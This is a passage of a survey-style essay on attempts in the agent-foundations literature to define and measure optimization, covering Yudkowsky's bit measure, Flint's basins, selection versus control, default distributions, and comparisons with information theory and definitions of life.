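The optimization proposals resemble the early stage in Chang's account, since Yudkowsky's formula, Flint's basins and Wentworth's description lengths each pick out something different. It is less clear that each has been productive in its own area. Some chemists also combined the systems. In another of Chang's examples, Svante Arrhenius's theory of solutions drew on three predecessors. In the literature on optimization, only MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used three earlier proposals, and they went no further.

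### Altair's essay and its critics

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended working without experiments. In the standard picture, a scientist looks for theories that explain observations and predict new ones, while a mathematician derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair is trying to understand agents, which are real, almost entirely through mathematics, and he is not yet sure which mathematical objects are right. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered together a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems.

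His two reasons were that powerful agents did not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and that the AI models of August 2025 did not show the phenomenon he was studying. He also thought he already had enough information about agents, from decades of living among people and intensive discussions with other researchers, and lacked only an understanding of it. He compared this to computing, where people invented fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers.

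Altair added that Alan Turing had worked out computability theory so that people could build better computers. A commenter doubted this, and another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing developed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement is provable. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. The corrected history makes Turing a weaker example for him, because Turing needed an exact definition of a procedure from the start, to prove that no procedure could do what Hilbert asked.

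The longest reply came from an account that is now anonymous. The critic argued that people find out through experiments whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real, and that somebody who can hardly imagine a relevant experiment has "precisely zero means" of discovering that a theory is wrong for its purpose. Most elegant mathematics never became useful, the critic added, but people hear only about the part that did, and computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models can both be studied now, and that if a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, there is little reason to trust it about future AI.

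The commenter aysja answered with a list of concepts that came from thinking rather than experiments, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that scientists had kept the successful theories because they later checked them against observations. Altair said that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and said he would look for ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have such a theory, and he thought it might take a few more years.

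Nate Showell compared the field to string theory and asked to see testable predictions. Altair said he did want a theory that could make them about current and near-future systems. Cole Wyeth gave an example from a neighbouring subject, where he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences generated by random programs without extra training. Apparently they are. Mateusz Bagiński found Altair's comparison with computing persuasive but thought a theory of agents might turn out more like the study of complex systems, in which researchers can prove some things and have to simulate the rest. Showell had also quoted Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, against treating intelligence like physics. Ngo replied that he had since changed his mind and would now treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

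The work on optimization contradicts the critic's strongest claim. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used three outcomes and some arithmetic to show that Yudkowsky's formula lacks a property claimed for it, and Krakovna and Kumar found by reasoning alone that their definition included every finite pattern. But these counterexamples only show that a definition conflicts with what people expected of it, not whether a definition that met those expectations would be useful. Experiments can also be relevant, since a short program could run the glider-gun experiment that Altair proposed in his 2023 drafts.

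### A comparison with continental philosophy

In 2026 someone who had recently begun working on agent foundations wrote that it sometimes reminded them of studying French philosophy at college. They were thinking of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whose algebraic symbols and graphs made his writing look rigorous without connecting it to evidence. They otherwise liked a series of posts in which the alignment researcher Andrew Critch started with an employee who struggles to keep work out of private life and ended with a formal definition of a boundary in terms of probabilities, but they worried that the definition was more precise than the loose metaphor behind it justified. They also thought that LessWrong made it hard to tell sketches from rigorous research, and that people used the label "epistemic status", meant to show how sure a writer is, as permission to claim anything.

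Readers pointed out that the post accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism, and that it gave few examples. One listed researchers who didn't fit the description, including Flint and Wentworth. Another argued that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, so it is better to spend decades looking for a way to study it in advance than to study what is easy to observe now. The writer agreed with much of this and said they were not against theory, but wanted theorists to state their assumptions, ideally as axioms. *Optimisation Measures* had done almost exactly that in 2023 and nobody built on it, so stating assumptions is evidently not enough to get others to build on a definition.

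One commenter, who had given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, concluded that the field consists of several fairly independent programs, most of them rooted in the idealized agents people were studying around 2014, and that it has no good way of building on progress when somebody makes some. They wondered why nobody was checking whether language models reason in the ways these theories describe, and thought a negative result would be as interesting as a positive one. They had not turned the talk into a post because they were intimidated by the thought of how the people they criticized would react.

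### Has anyone used the definitions?

The critics' complaint is easier to assess for optimization than for agent foundations as a whole, because optimization has only a few main proposals. The table lists the use or test that each proposal's author named and what others have done with the proposal.

| Proposal | Use or test named by its author | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Inferring from a result that an optimizer was at work | Muehlhauser's definition of intelligence; a result by dr s |
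| Altair (2012) | Power should be positive exactly when expected utility is rising | Criticism only |
| Flint (2020) | Sorting examples such as trees, satellites and bottle caps | Shah's arguments about AI risk; an exact version by Krakovna and Kumar |
| Wentworth (2021) | A better foundation for theories of agency, with no test | Criticism only |
| Krakovna and Kumar (2021) | Sorting patterns in the Game of Life | Nothing found |
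| Altair's drafts (2023) | Locating an optimizer by altering cells; not run | Scoring agents in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* |
| MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) | Seven requirements for a measure, but no use for it | Nothing found |

Yudkowsky's intended use partly failed, as the objection about likelihood ratios under *Measuring Optimization Power* showed. By 2012 a commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* was calling the measure "of little practical use". But later writers found uses for counting optimization in bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that there is no limit to how many bits of optimization a single bit of observation can make possible, a question Wentworth had asked. For example, suppose a machine prints 1,000 zeros if a person's choice of 0 or 1 matches a hidden bit, and 1,000 random bits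 otherwise. If the person wants only the zeros and every string is equally likely by default, someone who can see the hidden bit always scores 1,000 bits, while someone who has to guess averages about 500.

Flint's definition has been used the most in arguments about safety. Shah's reconstruction uses it, and so does Shimi, who followed the essay on paradigms with a description of alignment as the problem of optimization that has no known limit and that nobody can interrupt. Shimi meant the description to cover many different stories about how AI could go wrong, and adapted Flint's definition of "optimization" for it. But Shimi kept only the idea of pushing the world into a set of states, so the argument doesn't depend on basins or disturbances, the parts of Flint's definition that later critics worked on.

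None of the proposals in the table seems to have led to an experiment. The nearest case is MEG, the relative of Garrabrant's measure that MacDermott and others tested in a grid world, but it is hard to tell whether it was developed from the 2023 posts.

The way these researchers judge problems therefore partly explains how often they build on each other's definitions. If a definition's main purpose is to relieve confusion, readers have no reason to continue the work, whether or not it relieved theirs. Proposals that came with concrete cases, as Flint's did, gave other people something to check. The requirements behind the 2023 theorem were just as clear, but they described the measure, not a question someone could use it to answer.

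People in these discussions have suggested questions that a definition could be tested on. A commenter under *We are confused about agency* wanted to be able to design an agent whose useful properties can be calculated in advance, as a nuclear engineer can calculate how much energy and radiation a power plant will emit. Filan asked a narrower question, which was how to recognize an optimizer from source code. A definition that couldn't help with that would have failed at a specific task, so the next person to try would know what to fix.

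## Is there one thing to be defined?

Better norms and better-chosen problems would not produce a definition of optimization if the word covers several things. To settle what something is, people need to agree on enough cases to notice when a definition is wrong. They also need to agree on what the definition may take as given, and they need a use for it that would show which of two plausible definitions is better.

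Everyone in these discussions counts chess programs and natural selection as optimizing, and hardly anyone counts a bottle cap. They agree on few other cases. A reader of Altair's *Draft* suspected that a solar flare would qualify, and Altair replied that it probably would, in the way a ball rolling into a basin does.

Filan offered his Go player, with Shin Jinseo standing behind him, as an obvious optimizer. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* disputed this, arguing that if Filan wanted above all for his side to win, he failed to optimize by not handing over to Shin. He might still be doing well at something else, such as winning by himself.

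The same commenter described Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. Judged by results, Alice optimizes for destroying paintings. To avoid that conclusion, observers have to ask what pressing the button would usually do in worlds where someone has evidence like hers, which requires a probability distribution over worlds. If they use one distribution for everybody, anyone who starts from different beliefs will look foolish. If they use Alice's own, they have to find out what it is. Disagreements about cases like this therefore become disagreements about which distribution to use.

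### Selection and control

Demski, who had suggested the bottle cap, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people were using "optimizer" for two different things. Selection means trying many candidates and keeping the best. A program might generate and score thousands of candidates, such as sets of weights for a neural network, before it outputs one. It can generate any candidate, earlier tries don't change how good later ones are, and only the final output counts. Control means acting once in a single world. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it flies only one path. Each adjustment changes what it can do next, and the outcome is known too late to act on.

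Yudkowsky's 2008 formula measures how small a target a process hit within a space of possibilities. In selection, the program contains both the possibilities and their scores. If it draws 1,000 candidates at random and keeps the best, it scores 10.8 bits on average, which anyone can check. A missile takes only one path, so the observer has to choose what to compare it with. Suppose a missile that flew straight would hit one time in 16, and one that steered at random would hit one time in 1,024. The same hit is worth 4 bits if flying straight is the default and 10 if steering at random is. The observer may also have to supply the goal, since the missile may not contain any statement of it. Demski called the situation "fairly objective" in selection and "very subjective" in cases like the missile's. He thought Armstrong's objections to the 2008 measure called for better formulas, but that this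 problem called for different concepts.

Demski was responding to a 2019 account of "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that are themselves optimizers. The account counted a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition rules out bottle caps, but it also rules out plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without an explicit target. It may also rule out guided missiles, which can track a target and compute a course from formulas without comparing options. Demski worried that a system without such a search could still steer powerfully toward something its designers didn't want, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal.

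Demski did not have an exact version of the distinction. He considered three, and each had exceptions:

- Selection gets perfect feedback on each option. But many search algorithms get only noisy or partial feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- In selection, one choice doesn't affect the value of later ones. That is also true of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed odds, but the gambler wins or loses money on every pull, so Demski considered this control.
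- In selection, only the end result matters. Natural selection is a clear case of selection, yet it looks much more like a process in which every step counts.

Selection and control also occur inside each other. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves, which is selection. A good search algorithm also has to decide where to look next, which is a control problem because every look uses computing time.

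Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. This makes a single measure of optimization even harder to define. For example, a chess program that searches very thoroughly but misjudges which positions are good will excel at finding moves that rank high by its own evaluation, and still lose. How strongly it optimizes depends on whether we measure its search or its results in the game.

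### Optimization, agency and effort

Altair says that optimization needs only an ordering but agency needs a utility function, which makes agents a special type of optimizer. He suspects that work on agents would be clearer if everyone first agreed on a framework for optimizers in general. In the *Draft* he avoids the phrase "preference ordering" for the general case because it suggests a mind that has the preferences.

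A co-author of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wasn't sure that utilities belong only to agents. Suppose a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. Those frequencies could serve as something like a utility function for the hill. But the co-author saw that this "gets a bit circular", because one would infer the goal from what the system usually does and then measure how well the system achieves it. Another reader pointed out that gradient descent seems to be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Altair accepted this but said he used "agent" differently, and that applying the word to gradient descent seemed far from its ordinary meaning.

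*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* further challenges Altair's distinction, because an ordering often cannot rank uncertain results and most real environments are uncertain in practice. An observer who wants to compare two processes with uncertain results therefore needs more than an ordering. This doesn't imply that the processes themselves, such as natural selection, have utility functions. An ordering may still be enough to define optimization, as Altair intends, but not to measure it.

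Optimization power and effort can also differ greatly. The commenter who distinguished them under *Measuring Optimization Power* compared effort to the amount of computation used, roughly the number of rounds of search times the computation each round takes. Another comment there gives the extreme example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin somehow survived. By Yudkowsky's formula, all this amounts to at most about one bit of optimization power.

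A program that plays provably correct checkers is at the other extreme. Yudkowsky called it the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the usual starting position, though not necessarily the most efficient, and thought it didn't matter that its play was deterministic. When a reader proposed giving more credit for finding the highest peak in a mountain range than for climbing a single hill, he answered that this was an attempt to measure effort. He argued that how rugged the landscape is depends on who is searching it, and that a problem that is hard for one mind may be very easy for another.

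A searcher that guesses blindly needs about 2ᵇ guesses on average to find a result worth b bits, so its power and effort are directly related. That relationship no longer holds if the searcher knows anything about the problem's structure. Much of the 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and Legg was about structured problems, so they could disagree about a program's "power" without disagreeing about anything it did.

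### The default distribution

In the comments on the 2023 post, Garrett Baker objected that comparing results with a default makes optimization depend on what the observer knows. The more someone learns about how an agent works, the better they can predict its results, and so the less optimized those results should seem. A programmer who knew exactly what result an algorithm would reach would have to say that it wasn't an optimization algorithm.

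One reply was that Yudkowsky's measure is meant to be relative to a prior without an optimizer. The result stops being surprising once someone takes the optimizer into account, but it is no less optimized.

Baker was not satisfied, because someone who knew everything would still find no optimizers. Nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. The reply was that the bits measure optimization but don't define it, just as an object has a length but "a thing with length" doesn't define an object. Another reader thought the comparison failed because length is a property of the object, while a probability depends on who holds it.

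This reader's example was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default treats all outcomes as equally likely, getting one scores the same in both places. A default that accounts for the surroundings captures the difference. If the chance of a taco is one in four in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, the scores are 2 bits and about 20 bits. But the reader asked how anyone would know those chances, and called choosing the default "the entire problem, basically", because setting them requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

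The word "default" also doesn't specify what the person would otherwise be doing. If the default is someone who sits still, the two scores may be close, because that person is unlikely to get a taco even in Berkeley. The scores differ widely if the default is someone who wanders at random, and even more if it is someone who usually buys lunch.

Altair's *Draft* leaves the same choice open in an example about a rocket that brings samples to Earth from another planet. The default could spread the samples evenly over all the space around both planets. It could also cover only the outcomes that release as much energy as the rocket's fuel contains, or only the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. Altair accepted that there is not always an objective choice and that the number depends on what one wants to measure against.

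A defender of the 2023 measures answered Baker with the example of a robot that tidies a room. The defender gives the room only one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot. With the robot it is tidy, which scores 11 bits. Learning more about the robot doesn't change the score, because the default describes a world without it. Becoming surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score. Someone who objects to imagining a world without the robot can instead set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only once.

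This answers Baker's objection as he first put it, but his point about someone who knows everything needs a different reply. If that person also knows exactly what would happen without the robot, the default gives one outcome a probability of 1. Any result that ranks above that outcome then scores infinitely many bits, and any other result scores 0. Baker was wrong that the score always vanishes, but it no longer measures an amount. The defender had noted that the default must avoid probabilities of zero, which amounts to requiring some uncertainty about what would happen without the robot.

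Repeating the experiment would supply that uncertainty without using anyone's beliefs. If people left 2,048 messy rooms alone and later found one of them tidy, one in 2,048 would be an observed frequency. It would still depend on which rooms they had included, but a default of this kind is as objective as a crime rate, which anyone can check once they know the city and years it covers.

Another reader thought it was a mistake to try to do without a default. Suppose someone ranks "the laws of physics continue unbroken" above an enormous list of ways the laws could break. If each item on the list counts equally, this person gets nearly the best possible score every day for doing nothing. The reader argued that a measure that appears to have no default still has a hidden one.

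### Every rock is a maximizer

Daniel Herrmann and three colleagues took up a related problem in *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022). For many systems, we can invent beliefs and a utility function that make anything the system does count as maximizing expected utility. For example, a rock is a perfect maximizer if we give it a utility function that ranks sitting still highest, or rolling when something bumps it. So we can't predict anything about a system from the claim that it maximizes utility unless other facts limit which utility functions are allowed.

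The post uses money to illustrate such a limit, though a weak one. If someone pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, then another dollar to swap it back, either they are irrational, or they have no utility function over apples and oranges, or they don't care about having more money.

A commenter on the 2023 post called having a utility function "a noninteresting property that everything has" and tried to exclude the trivial ones. One suggestion was that the function should never reach a point where it ranks all possible futures equally. This would exclude a system whose utility depends only on reaching some state by Tuesday. It would not exclude a rock that gains a point for every second it stays put, because its future score always depends on whether it moves.

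Requiring goals to be simple, as Yudkowsky and Altair did in different ways, doesn't exclude the rock either, because "stay put" is about as simple as a goal can be. A default that reflects how rocks behave does exclude it. If an undisturbed rock is almost certain to stay where it is, it scores almost nothing for staying there. But if the default treats every position in the landscape as equally likely, the rock gets a high score. Whether something counts as an optimizer therefore depends largely on the default, and these writers agree less about the default than about any other input.

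### Information, intelligence and life

Information is the comparison that the authors of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoped would fit. In 1948, Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to vary continuously with the probabilities and to rise with the number of equally likely options. He also required consistency when someone breaks one choice into two successive ones. Only one formula meets these requirements, apart from the choice of unit:

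H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon wrote that the theory didn't need this theorem and that the real justification of the definitions was in what followed from them. For example, if a source sends the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the formula gives 1.75 bits per letter. Encoding the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no code that lets the receiver recover every message has a lower average.

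This use could also decide between rival answers. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Shannon subtracted the uncertainty that remains after the receiver has seen the output, which gives 919 bits of information a second. He then proved that this is the highest rate at which anyone can send messages through the channel with as few errors as they like. Counting the correct digits would give 990 bits a second instead. But if the noise were so bad that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the digits would still come out right by luck. Counting correct digits would then give 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin, while Shannon's method would give 0.

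An engineer who relied on the figure of 990 would find that too many messages arrived damaged, but nothing goes wrong for someone who assigns the taco in the desert 2 bits instead of 20. The 2023 requirements for optimization had no such test to meet either, and Proposition 1 led back to expected utility.

Intelligence is a less encouraging comparison. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter published a collection of about seventy definitions of it by psychologists, AI researchers and others. They looked for what the definitions had in common and condensed it into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave this a mathematical form:

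Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum is over computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the sum, and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The definition showed what had been kept from earlier definitions, though it did not end the argument about intelligence.

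A similar collection for optimization would be harder to condense. Most definitions of intelligence describe an individual's ability. Among definitions of optimization, Yudkowsky's formula scores a result, Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system, and Dovetail's applies to a path through a set of states. Before anyone can look for what these have in common, someone has to work out how a score for a result relates to a property of a system.

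The debate over how to define life is the closest match. Biologists and philosophers have proposed many definitions, and others have answered with counterexamples. Definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on evolution have trouble including mules, which are sterile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", might include viruses while excluding mules. *The Meaning of ‘Life’* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of agreed cases. Elephants and oak trees are surely alive, but viruses and prions are questionable.

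The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2012) that defining life is "either impossible or pointless". In his view, people who try to define life must mean either the everyday concept or a scientific one.

If the attempts are meant to define the everyday concept of optimization, the psychology of concepts suggests that they will fail. People sort typical examples of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking a list of necessary conditions. They seem to rely on resemblance to typical cases, memories of particular examples or rough theories. Someone writing a definition could set aside the judgments that don't fit, but there are many ways to choose which ones, and each would give a different definition.

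Machery allowed that life might be definable as a scientific concept, but thought there would be too many definitions. Researchers who study life's origins want a definition loose enough to cover the simplest systems. People who claim to have created life inside a computer need a demanding one, so that meeting it is impressive. Synthetic biologists can watch for evolution in the laboratory, but a probe on another planet won't be there long enough to detect any. Since these groups want different things, he saw no reason to expect them to agree and no benefit in making them agree.

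Machery also noticed that scientists often say they want a theoretical definition but reject each other's proposals by appealing to cases. A counterexample works only if both sides already share a concept. Since they disagree about the theoretical concept, the shared one must be the everyday one. Similarly, the writers on optimization want a mathematical definition that would support arguments about AI, but they test proposals against bottle caps, livers and tacos.

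The second half of the dilemma also applies to optimization. These writers want definitions for purposes as different as recognizing an optimizer from its source code and proving broad theorems, and there is no obvious reason why one definition should serve them all. A definition of life at least helps the builders of a space probe decide what to look for, but few of the definitions of optimization have had any comparable use.

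### The argument for one concept

Definitions with different purposes can still use the same quantity. In a footnote to the *Draft*, Altair compared optimization to energy. Physicists have separate formulas for kinetic, gravitational and electrical energy, but they measure all of them in joules and use one word for the general concept. On this view, having several measures of optimization is not evidence that optimization is several different things.

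*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* offers some mathematical support for this. It argues that Flint's and Yudkowsky's definitions are roughly equivalent under certain assumptions. The natural way to measure the size of Flint's target set is by its probability, so a small target is an improbable one, as in Yudkowsky's formula.

For example, suppose a ball in a valley is equally likely by default to lie in any of 1,024 patches, ranked from highest to lowest, with the lowest as the best. A ball that ends up in the lowest patch scores 10 bits. Flint's definition adds that it would have scored the same 10 bits from any starting point on the slopes, and after a push. Effort can be measured by the roughly 1,024 tries in which a blind searcher could find the same patch. An agent might choose the patch because it wanted to be there. All four descriptions involve bits of improbability,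 but the first is about how good a single result was, the second about how reliably the system would repeat it, the third about how much effort it took, and the fourth about what caused it.

Herrmann and colleagues thought this left some difficulties. If the target has to be improbable, anyone who knows that an optimizer is present will no longer consider it improbable. This is a version of Baker's complaint. A reader suggested measuring the target's size as if no agent were there. Herrmann and colleagues agreed that this might work, but said it can be hard to specify what would happen without the agent.

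Physicists have a shared unit for energy, and they also have rules for how much of one kind of energy can become another. When a falling weight turns a paddle in a tank of water, for example, each joule warms the water by a fixed amount. Blind search has a similar rule, which relates bits to the number of guesses, but nobody in this literature has found one for searches that exploit the structure of a problem. Such a rule would have to distinguish the subtraction program from the logic solver in the 2012 thread, even though the two can score the same number of bits.
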